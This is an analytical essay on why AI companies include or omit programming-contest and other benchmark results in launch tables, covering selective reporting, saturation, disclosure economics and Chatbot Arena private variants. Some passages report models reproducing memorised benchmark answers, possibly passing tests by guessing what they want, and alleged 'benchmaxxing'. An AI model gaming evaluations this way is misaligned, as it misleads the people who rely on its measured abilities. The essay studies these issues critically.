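Many developers also train their models on contest problems. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Nvidia collected about 165,000 programming problems from Codeforces, AtCoder and similar sites. When a problem had tests, Nvidia trained the model only on solutions that passed them, and it later used reinforcement learning on contest problems. A contest score is a direct check on whether this training worked. But OpenAI trained o1 and o3 in a similar way and still stopped publishing ratings, so the training explains why a developer would run the test better than why it would publish the result.

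Researchers can download an open-weight model and rerun its tests, so its developer may want to publish results that others can check. Nvidia reran V3.2-Speciale, and DeepSeek described its V4 test in enough detail for others to imitate it. The V4.1-Flash report doesn't fit this explanation well, because it uses an internal benchmark, and nobody can repeat that test without knowing which problems it contains.

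The best-supported explanation for why these developers still publish contest results is that contests are among the tests where open-weight models compare best with closed ones. In the main table of *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Pro is first in only three of 22 rows: LiveCodeBench, Codeforces and a set of mathematics problems. The much smaller V4-Flash tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro on Codeforces at 3052, but scored 34.1% against Gemini's 75.6% on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge. Small models from other developers can also compare well on contests. In Nvidia's test, its 30-billion-parameter Nemotron-Cascade 2 matched gpt-oss-120b's rating of 2320 and was only 30 points behind a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters.

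Nemotron-Cascade 2 solved none of the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems from the second quarter of 2025, while GPT-5.2 solved 23.1% of them. A rating based mostly on easier problems can make a small model look closer to the best models than it is.

DeepSeek has also given contests less space as its models have improved on other benchmarks. In September 2026, V4.1-Flash beat every rival in DeepSeek's table on six agentic benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE. The chart on the report's first page shows only agentic benchmarks. LiveCodeBench no longer has a row in the main table and appears only in an average and an appendix, where DeepSeek describes it as saturated. This is consistent with the idea that DeepSeek featured contests because it did well on them, but it may just have followed its customers, since demand for coding agents was growing across the industry.

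## GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4: launch tables without a programming contest

OpenAI and Google both launched flagship models in the autumn of 2026, and neither put a programming contest in its launch table. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and added the more capable Gemini 4 Carbon in November. OpenAI had won both AtCoder finals in July, and Argon and Astra later got perfect scores in an outside test on olympiad problems. Saturation is therefore a more likely reason for the omission than weak results.

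### The coding tests in OpenAI's table

The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has 40 rows, six of them about coding.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% | 52.6% | 44.5% | 55.8% | 19.1% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 72.7% | 74.1% | 73.7% | 69.9% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 60.6% | 64.5% | 63.6% | 64.9% | 63.6% | 56.3% |
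| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 47.5% | 53.3% | 53.4% | 53.5% | 50.9% | 43.6% |
| Internal database migration tasks | 42.7% | 63.9% | blank | 50.3% | 57.8% | blank |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 65.1 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 67.2 | blank | 61.2 |

In Terminal-Bench, the model works at a command line, where it can run programs, edit files and choose when to stop. Version 4.0 is far harder than earlier versions and shows differences between models that version 2.1 no longer could. *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*, from the software company Vellum, reproduces Google's own results on version 2.1, where Gemini 3.8 Flash led with 89.4%, followed by Opus 5 with 89.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 88.8%. On version 4.0, the same three models range from 19.1% to 52.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is last.

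DeepSWE asks the model to build a described feature in a software project. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* calls it "Long-Horizon Software Engineering", meaning that each task takes many steps and the model has to finish it without help. Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.3 percentage points. Each of DeepSWE's 113 tasks is worth almost 0.9 points, and the standard error of one run at this level is about four points, so the row can't establish which of the top three models is best. Vellum also notes that Meta reported 75.4% for its Muse Spark 1.3 earlier in the same week. OpenAI's table has no column for that model, which would have taken first place from Astra.

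FrontierCode and the Coding Agent Index come from outside companies. FrontierCode checks whether a maintainer could merge the model's work. OpenAI wrote the database migration test itself and gives no description of it beyond its name.

OpenAI calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date", but Astra is first in only three of the six rows. One is OpenAI's own test and another is the near-tie on DeepSWE. The third, Terminal-Bench 4.0, is better evidence for the claim, although Astra leads Fable 5.1 by only 2.1 points there.

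### The coding tests in Google's table

Google described Argon as a model for "real-world coding" in the summary of its first announcement, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The results table on Google DeepMind's website on 11 November, after Carbon's launch, had 17 rows, three of them under the heading "Agentic coding".

| Test | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
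|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-sweep | blank | 9.6% | 2.9% | 3.6% | 9.5% |
| FrontierSWE 2 | 55.0% | 61.2% | 56.3% | 62.3% | 65.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, run by Artificial Analysis | 57.1% | 65.2% | 52.0% | 59.6% | 59.1% |

Proximal's FrontierSWE tests models on long software projects. The scores Google lists for the three rival models match those in Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2, so both companies probably took them from the same source. Google doesn't describe SWE-sweep beyond the heading. The highest score is below 10%, so models have plenty of room to improve, but without the number of tasks a reader can't tell whether Carbon's 0.1-point lead over Astra is meaningful.

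Terminal-Bench 4.0 is the only coding test in both tables, and the scores differ. OpenAI's table lists Astra at 57.9% and Fable 5.1 at 55.8%, the score Anthropic had published for its own model. Google's table lists 59.1% and 52.0%, as measured by Artificial Analysis. Astra therefore leads Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points in OpenAI's table and 7.1 in Google's. Artificial Analysis may have used a different harness or counted refused requests differently. Fable 5.1's scores differ even more on Terminal-Bench-Science, a related test of scientific work, where it has 52.6% in OpenAI's table and 43.3% in Google's.

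Google also left DeepSWE and FrontierCode, both of which OpenAI reported, out of the Gemini 4 table. It had used DeepSWE to promote Gemini 3.8 Flash in September. Weak scores could explain the omissions, but Google did include FrontierSWE 2, where Astra and Opus 5.5 both beat Carbon.

### Contest results outside the tables

A contest missing from a launch table could still appear in a longer document, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's LiveCodeBench Pro rating did in February. Google's *Model cards* index lists a card for Argon updated on 13 October. *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an article from the automated fact-checking site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that a search of the card's text found none of nine rival names. Any contest score in the text would therefore have no named rival beside it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers safeguards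 and dangerous capabilities, so a contest rating would be out of place there.

OpenAI continued the pattern on 17 November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The headings in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* cover professional documents, computer use, web design, "cleaner code style" and cybersecurity. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI's coding evidence included FrontierCode 2.0, on which Sol scored within 0.5 points of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. Several other claims also pair a score with a cost.

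OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has capability chapters on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI uses them to judge whether a model is dangerous, and none has a contest in its title.

### Blank cells, private tests and footnotes

Of the 40 rows in Astra's table, 13 have no score for any other company's model. OpenAI says it left Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry tests because the two models refused most of the questions. That doesn't explain why Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have no scores on those tests either. Gemini 3.8 Flash has scores in only eight of the 40 rows, five of them on coding.

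Only six of the 85 cells in Google's table are blank. One is for Argon's score on SWE-sweep, a test Google could have run on its own model at any time. Google may have adopted SWE-sweep after Argon's launch and not gone back to test Argon. The table also has no column for Claude Fable 5.2, probably because Google had too little time to add one. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores on the foundation's puzzle tests, dates Fable 5.2 to 9 November and Carbon to 10 November.

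Eight rows in Astra's table have "internal" in their names. In those rows, Astra beats every model OpenAI compares it with, but nobody outside the company can repeat the tests. An internal test can measure something useful that no public benchmark covers, and OpenAI can keep its tasks out of training data. But the reader has to trust both OpenAI's choice of tasks and the scores it reports.

The footnotes change how some scores should be read. OpenAI reports the highest score each model achieved at any effort setting, so a customer who uses one setting for everything may not get all the listed results. On ExploitBench (June–August 2026), a test of attacks on recent browser vulnerabilities, Astra is listed at 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 5.5%. According to a footnote, a limit of 300 turns held Sol back, and it scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Measured against that score,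 Astra's improvement is a little more than threefold instead of sevenfold.

On FrontierCode, OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files, both of which the test penalises. OpenAI says it did not optimise the instruction for the test and that the wording resembles the instructions in its Codex tool. Anthropic had published Claude's scores from its own tests, which used no such instruction. Astra therefore had some help that Claude did not have in those tests, and it still finished slightly behind Fable 5.

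### Rows where the new model loses

Astra trails at least one rival in five of the 27 rows that include a rival's score. Its largest loss in percentage points is on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, where it scored 57.2%, compared with 65.0% for Fable 5.1, 63.8% for Fable 5 and 63.6% for Opus 5. It also trails on both FrontierCode sets and on two indexes from Artificial Analysis. OpenAI could have left these rows out and still had a long table, so it doesn't publish only the results that favour its model. However, other organisations built all five tests, and many readers would look for them.

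One of the losses also depends on the version of the test. One table uses version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where Astra trails Fable 5.1 by 61.2 points to 65.7. Google's table uses version 5.0, where Astra leads 57 to 49.

Google also reports tests on which its models lose. Opus 5.5 beats Carbon on OSWorld-2.1, a test of computer use, by 87.2% to 81.5%, and both Astra and Opus 5.5 beat it on FrontierSWE 2. Argon's table in October had 19 rows, and according to The Stochastic Parrot, Argon was first outright in 13, tied in one and behind in five. It is harder to argue that the companies left out contests to hide something when both publish losses on other tests and their contest results were better than many of the scores they published.

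### Vals AI's olympiad benchmark

The best recent outside comparison on contest problems is the IOI leaderboard from Vals AI, which uses the 18 tasks from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 olympiads. Each model works inside OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent. It gets the same files as a contestant, including the problem statement, sample tests and a sample grader. It can write and run its own tests but has no internet access.

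The model produces one final program for each task. Vals AI grades it on the official tests using the olympiad's scoring rules, then averages the scores across the six tasks in each year and across the three years. Argon and Astra both scored 100%, so each solved every subtask of every problem. On the 2026 tasks, that equals 600 points, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant. This is not an official olympiad result, because the models took the test after the event and under different conditions. But the 2026 tasks were released after the models in this group were trained, so memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation.

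Vals AI keeps two separate IOI boards because it changed the harness. The first version gave the model an interactive grading tool, so it could submit a program, see its score and try again. The second gives no feedback from the official tests, so the model has to choose when to stop without seeing a score. A model could therefore score higher on the first board without being any better at programming. The second version gives less feedback than the olympiad itself, where contestants see results for their submissions.

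Some models use up their whole output allowance on reasoning before they write any code, and the second harness lets them continue. Claude Sonnet 5 ran out this way on 13 of the 18 tasks and finished with 45.00%. If Vals AI had counted those 13 as failures, Sonnet 5 could have scored at most 28%.

The leaderboard also includes two DeepSeek models, V4.1-Flash and V4-Pro. DeepSeek's own Codeforces ratings put both near the best human contestants, with V4.1-Flash ahead. On the leaderboard's olympiad tasks, V4-Pro scored higher, 51.61% to 40.28%, and both were far behind Astra and Argon. The tests are too different to prove the ratings wrong, but a reader who knew only the ratings would have expected both models to do much better.

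### Did saturation push contests out?

For the models OpenAI chose to compare, olympiad problems are much more informative than two of the tests it kept, ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). This is true even though two perfect scores might suggest that olympiad problems are now too easy to be worth reporting.

| Model | IOI, run by Vals AI | ARC-AGI-1 | GPQA Diamond |
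|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.00% | 98.5% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.17% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.78% | 97.5% | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.33% | 97.5% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56.94% | blank | 95.3% |

*The last two columns are from OpenAI's launch table. Vals AI's scores are from November 2026.*

On the IOI tasks, Astra leads the next model in this table by almost nine points, and the scores span 43 points. On ARC-AGI-1, all the listed scores are within one point, and Fable 5, which isn't on Vals AI's board, ties with Astra. ARC Prize lists the same ARC-AGI-1 score, 98.5%, for Argon, Fable 5.2, Carbon, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and GPT-6.2, all from October and November. If OpenAI removed tests because they no longer separated the best models, ARC-AGI-1 should have been one of the first it removed.

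Vals AI may not have published these scores by September, but OpenAI could have run the olympiad tasks itself. A perfect score on them would have fitted easily into the opening paragraph of the Astra announcement, where OpenAI promotes similar results. It says the model "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, where it scored 99.9%. It also reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench.

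Saturation is a more plausible explanation for Google. In the November table, Carbon scores above 90% on only one test, the long-document test GraphWalks. Google left out ARC-AGI-3, although ARC Prize lists Carbon at 99.09% and Argon at 97.46%. Google seems to prefer tests that leave its next model room to improve or that look more like paid work. An IOI row would also have shown Argon tied with Astra, so Google had less to gain from including it than OpenAI did.

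Saturation of one benchmark also doesn't explain why a company would abandon a whole type of test. When scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 bunched near 89%, OpenAI and Google moved to version 4.0. They could likewise have moved to harder contest problems, such as the ones in July's AtCoder final that took OpenAI's own system hours to solve.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI has explained in detail why it stopped reporting one benchmark. On 23 February 2026, it published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, which gives two reasons: some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, and models had seen some of the answers in training.

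OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 software-repair tasks, with three experts on each, and keeping 500. For the new audit, it selected 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, though the task description never mentioned that name, so a correct repair with a different function name failed.
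- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description left out. One task described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%. If models could not solve any of those, the highest possible score would be just under 84%.

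To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the reference solution and adapt its questions, while another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, it recalled a project's release notes, which named an option that the hidden tests required.

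The flaws found in OpenAI's audit did not keep scores down for long. The best score reached 97% by September 2026, leaving only 15 tasks unsolved, so the leading model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible. The audit seems to have overstated how hard those tasks were to pass, though the model may have passed them by remembering the answers, as OpenAI feared, or by guessing what the tests wanted.

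OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that recommendation too. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents working with a researcher confirmed faults in 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers confirmed faults in 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The true share could be higher, since both reviews covered only flagged tasks. Astra's launch table has no version of SWE-bench.

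Both withdrawals were convenient for OpenAI. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 was within 0.1 points of the record on SWE-bench Verified, and by the summer Claude models led GPT-5.6 Sol by about 15 points on SWE-bench Pro. But OpenAI published its methods and, for SWE-bench Verified, named individual tasks. Readers can therefore judge the criticism without trusting OpenAI's motives. OpenAI gave no comparable explanation when it stopped reporting Codeforces.

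### The dispute over Gemini 4's coding

On 30 September, the day Google announced Argon, Bloomberg reported that the model did well on common benchmarks but struggled with some coding tasks when Google employees used it. 凤凰网's *谷歌发布旗舰AI模型Gemini 4 Argon 内部质疑编程实战表现* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, attributes this to people with direct knowledge of the work. Some employees thought Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra were improving faster than Gemini, while others thought Google had caught up.

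*追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*, a second Chinese account, by 鲍, adds that one of Bloomberg's sources singled out front-end design. Two people familiar with the model said it seemed to suffer from "benchmaxxing", the pursuit of higher benchmark scores at the expense of usefulness. Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, compared this to a parent boasting about a child's SAT score.

Schoon (2026) reported in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* that Google called the claims about the model's coding inaccurate. Google referred Bloomberg to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said the week before that Google was at the frontier. An unnamed employee familiar with Gemini 4's development told Bloomberg that Google had tested the model rigorously and that it did not struggle with messy, real programming tasks.

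When Google released Argon more widely two weeks later, it offered evidence from its own use. Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports that Google engineers using Argon increased their submissions of AI-written code by more than 35% and reversed nearly a third fewer changes. The Chrome team used it to finish months of restructuring work in weeks. These results are more relevant to the dispute than another benchmark score would be, but Google selected them, and they provide little evidence about front-end design.

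Google's November table partly supports the critics. Astra and Opus 5.5 both beat Argon on FrontierSWE 2 and Terminal-Bench 4.0, the two coding tests for which Argon has a score. On FrontierSWE 2, Argon came last of the five models, 10.5 points behind Astra, even though both had solved every olympiad task in Vals AI's test. So a perfect contest score in Argon's launch table would have done little to settle the argument about its coding.

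## Why companies leave results out, and what could change that

Companies have rarely explained why a programming contest is missing from a launch table. Anthropic gave a general reason in 2025, and Google explained one blank cell. For the other omissions, outsiders have to infer the reason from what the company was selling, what else it published and how well its models did elsewhere.

| Company and model | Date | Contest result published at launch | Reason given |
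|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | March 2023 | Codeforces, 392 | none |
| OpenAI, o1 to o3-pro | September 2024 to June 2025 | Codeforces, up to 2748 | contests are hard and easy to grade objectively |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Codeforces, 2622 | none |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | August 2025 | absent | none |
| Google, Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | Codeforces, 3455; blank for GPT-5.2 | timeouts (for the blank) |
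| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | LiveCodeBench Pro, 2887 | none |
| DeepSeek, V4-Pro (final version) | August 2026 | absent | none |
| DeepSeek, V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | Codeforces, 3471 | none |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | absent | none |
| Google, Gemini 4 | September to November 2026 | absent | none |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2 | February 2025 to November 2026 | absent | business tasks matter more than contest problems (2025 only) |

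### Testing the explanations against the cases

A company might leave out a contest because its model did badly. That explanation fits Anthropic's 2025 launches, when Claude was well behind its rivals on LiveCodeBench. It may also fit GPT-5, which DeepSeek later rated below the figure OpenAI had advertised for o3. But GPT-5 did well at the ICPC World Finals, which makes a bad result less likely.

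Weak scores don't explain why companies left results out in 2026. OpenAI won both AtCoder finals two months before it launched Astra, a Claude model led an outside LiveCodeBench ranking in September, and DeepSeek published a rating of 3348 for V4-Pro a month after leaving Codeforces out. Conversely, OpenAI published a terrible rating for GPT-4 in a table of mostly good results.

Saturation could explain DeepSeek's decision to move LiveCodeBench to an appendix, and it probably played a part in Google's choices for Gemini 4. It doesn't explain OpenAI's choices for GPT-5, since models could still improve on Codeforces in August 2025. It is also a weak explanation for Astra, since OpenAI kept other saturated tests in the table.

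The kind of product being sold explains more of the cases. OpenAI and Google cited contests for o1, o3 and Deep Think, which they sold on long reasoning about hard problems. They left contests out for GPT-5 and Gemini 4, which they promoted for real software work, as Anthropic did for Claude. For that kind of product, a company can offer numbers that are more useful to a buyer than a contest rating. OpenAI reports that in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. A business can use these figures to estimate how much working time it would save.

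Customer demand doesn't explain every choice, though. OpenAI kept two mathematics contests in GPT-5's table and abstract puzzles in Astra's, neither of which resembles most customers' work. It also published Codeforces ratings for gpt-oss, which was as much a product for developers as GPT-5. And a company can justify almost any choice of tests by saying it reflects what customers want. The explanation is most convincing for Anthropic, which stated its priorities at the time and kept leaving contests out after Claude's results had improved.

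Contamination is a poor reason to drop Codeforces, because the site regularly adds new problems. It is a better reason to drop a fixed set of old contest problems, such as an early version of LiveCodeBench.

Cost and limited access better explain why a company leaves out rivals' results than why it leaves out its own. Google and DeepSeek both said some cells in their tables were blank because they had trouble reaching rivals' services. But a company always has access to its own model, and running a contest test on it is cheap unless the company chooses to generate a huge number of programs per problem.

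In the live contests of 2025, OpenAI and Google entered systems that customers couldn't buy. Putting those results in a product's launch table would have been misleading, so the companies had a good reason to announce them separately. This reason is weaker for OpenAI's win in AtCoder's algorithm division in July 2026, which came from a system much closer to a product. The same concern applied to an o3 rating that depended on choosing among a large number of programs, but OpenAI advertised it anyway.

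Several explanations fit some of the cases, but none fits all of them. Choosing which results to publish changes what the published ones mean, even if the company doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

### How selection alone can produce a lead

Suppose two models are equally good and a company tests both on 20 benchmarks. Chance gives one model a small lead on each benchmark. If we measure the leads in standard deviations of the score difference, they follow a bell curve centred on zero, so the company's model has an average lead of about zero across all 20. If the company reports only the eight benchmarks where its model had the largest leads, the average lead is about 0.93 standard deviations.

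This follows from the expected size of each lead when the 20 are sorted. The largest is 1.87 on average, the second 1.41, the third 1.13, and so on down to 0.31 for the eighth. The mean of these eight numbers is 0.93. The same calculation works for any number of reported tests:

| Tests reported out of 20 | Average lead, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.93 |
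| 4 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.87 |

Each model's score on a benchmark the size of DeepSWE has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 5.7 points. If a company ran 20 such tests and reported only its best eight, its model would appear to lead a rival by about five points on average, even if it were no better.

The reported results would also look consistent. The company's model would win all eight in about 87% of cases, since it only has to be ahead on eight of the 20. A reader who thought the eight were a random sample would put the standard error of their average at about 0.35, so a lead of 0.93 would look like strong evidence. Even a model that was half a standard deviation worse on every test would appear 0.43 ahead.

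Real launch tables are less extreme. The tables for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 include several losses, which a company would have removed if it cared only about leads. Real models also differ in what they do well, so a company that picks its best tests will often pick real strengths rather than lucky results. Those leads would survive if someone repeated the tests, but they would still be poor evidence of how the model does on the tests the company left out.

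Launch posts from 2024 show how hard it is to tell why a company left a result out. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o post included only six of the ten standard benchmarks Anthropic had used for Claude 3. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Claude on the other four, but OpenAI had published nothing that would settle the question. A company can also choose which version of a rival's model to compare against. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with the original GPT-4, using scores OpenAI had published a year earlier. According to Chan, the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude on more than half of the benchmarks on which both had been tested.

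The scores companies do publish are usually accurate. The research organisation Epoch AI compared published scores on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond with its own runs for one model from each of eight developers, and found no statistically significant differences. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers themselves, and these averaged about 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, which could easily be chance. The comparison could have missed a small exaggeration, because each of Epoch AI's scores has a standard error of two to three points. Most developers also report GPQA Diamond whether or not they lead on it, so the comparison can't show whether they favour tests on which they do well. Such selection can make a launch table misleading even if every score in it is accurate.

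### When silence is bad news

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows the quality of a product and decides whether to reveal it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may leave the box unlabelled, but may not lie. A buyer who sees no label can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have earned more by writing "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Sellers know that buyers reason like this, so they reveal the true number.

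*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything hidden is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. An AI company is in a similar position because it can publish or hide any of its many benchmark scores, but outsiders might catch false ones. If the argument applied fully to launch tables, readers would assume the worst about every missing contest, and companies would publish all their results.

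The argument works only if buyers know that the seller has the information. Milgrom states this as a condition that the buyer can detect any withholding. Grossman also assumes that the seller can communicate and prove the facts at almost no cost, which is true of the number of apples in a box but not of a doctor's skill. A contest score is nearly as easy to communicate as the number of apples. The main difference is that readers of a launch table usually don't know whether the company ran the test.

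*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. One of them fits missing benchmarks well. *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2012) describes it as a model in which a manager learns the firm's value only with a certain probability. A manager who learns bad news can stay quiet, because investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

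To apply this to a benchmark, suppose a company ran the test with probability q, and before launch readers consider every score between 0 and 1 equally likely. Let c be the score readers would assume if the company published nothing. The company wants readers to think as highly of the model as possible, so it will publish any score above c and hide any score below it.

Two groups of companies stay silent. Those that never ran the test make up a share 1 − q of all companies, and their models would have scored 1/2 on average. Those that ran it and scored below c make up a share qc, with an average score of c/2. Readers who see no score should assume the average over both groups, and this average must equal the cutoff:

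c = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + qc × c/2] / [(1 − q) + qc]

The solution is

c = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

| Chance that the company ran the test | Scores withheld | Companies that stay silent | Share of silent companies hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.8 | below 0.31 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.95 | below 0.18 | 22% | 78% |
| 0.99 | below 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | none | none | |

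If the probability that the company ran the test is 0.8, it withholds scores below about 0.31. At 0.5, it withholds those below about 0.41, because readers have less reason to suspect a silent company. The model predicts that as tests become cheaper and more routine, companies will hide fewer scores, but readers will be more suspicious of any company that still reports nothing. The model gives Grossman's and Milgrom's result of full disclosure only when readers are certain that the company ran the test.

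In the model, a company that ran the test leaves out the result only because of its score. In practice, a company may also leave out a good score because it considers the test irrelevant. For readers, this has the same effect as not having run the test, so q should be the probability that the company ran the test and would have published a good score. This probability is close to zero for Anthropic, which has repeatedly left programming contests out of its launches, including when outside results were favourable. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about its score from another omission.

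OpenAI was in a different position when it launched GPT-5, because it had published Codeforces ratings for more than two years. Under the model, readers had good reason to suspect a disappointing result, although the ICPC result later weakened that suspicion. The same reasoning would have misled them about DeepSeek's V4-Pro, because DeepSeek also had a long record of publishing ratings and V4-Pro's rating turned out to be very good.

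### Do people treat silence as bad news?

Experiments suggest that people are not suspicious enough when information is withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, had 324 people play a disclosure game for 45 rounds. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. The sender earned more when the guess was higher, and the receiver earned more when it was closer to the truth. Every sender knew the number, so by Grossman's and Milgrom's reasoning a receiver who was told nothing should have guessed 1.

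About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most senders with a 2 kept quiet. Keeping quiet was the right choice for them, because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Receivers knew that senders would almost never reveal a 1, but underestimated how often they would reveal a 2 or 3. Participants still made this mistake after playing both roles. Play reached the predicted outcome only when participants learned the true number after every round. Statistics on how often senders revealed each number, given towards the end of the session, were not enough.

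Unlike the participants in this game, who knew that the sender was holding something back, readers of a launch table may not notice that a contest is missing. News coverage tends to start from the results the company selected. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, for example, The Next Web (2026) cites OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench 4.0, and describes the published benchmarks as more concrete evidence than OpenAI's claims about artificial general intelligence. That judgement is fair, but it doesn't prompt readers to consider whether any results are missing.

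Readers also have little power to make companies disclose more. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the model cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how thoroughly the cards covered safety and governance. Coverage depended mainly on which company wrote the card. If users avoided models with thin documentation, the most popular models should have had fuller cards. The study counted safety keywords rather than benchmark scores, so it is only indirect evidence about launch tables.

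### Private tests before the release of Llama 4

The best direct evidence that AI companies publish selectively comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled its votes between January and March 2025 to look for models that companies were testing under false names. They found 10 from Google and 27 from Meta, all of Meta's shortly before it released Llama 4. Meta's total was 43 when they included the site's separate ranking for models that handle images. The companies could see the ratings and did not have to publish them. According to the conference version of the paper, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

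This is the selection problem from the 20 benchmarks, but with many versions of one model instead of many tests. Each rating depends partly on luck because it comes from a limited number of votes, so the highest of several ratings is too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good.

How much a company gains is less clear. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants and reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage but about 50 points for 20 in another. These figures are inconsistent, since more variants should give a larger gain. Singh and colleagues also had no access to the ratings of Meta's private variants, so they couldn't calculate what Meta gained.

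They ran a small experiment on the real site, submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The margins of error were around 20 points or more in each direction, so the 17-point gap between the identical copies is about what chance would produce. The experiment shows that luck can move a model several places, but two copies are too few to measure the gain from testing 27.

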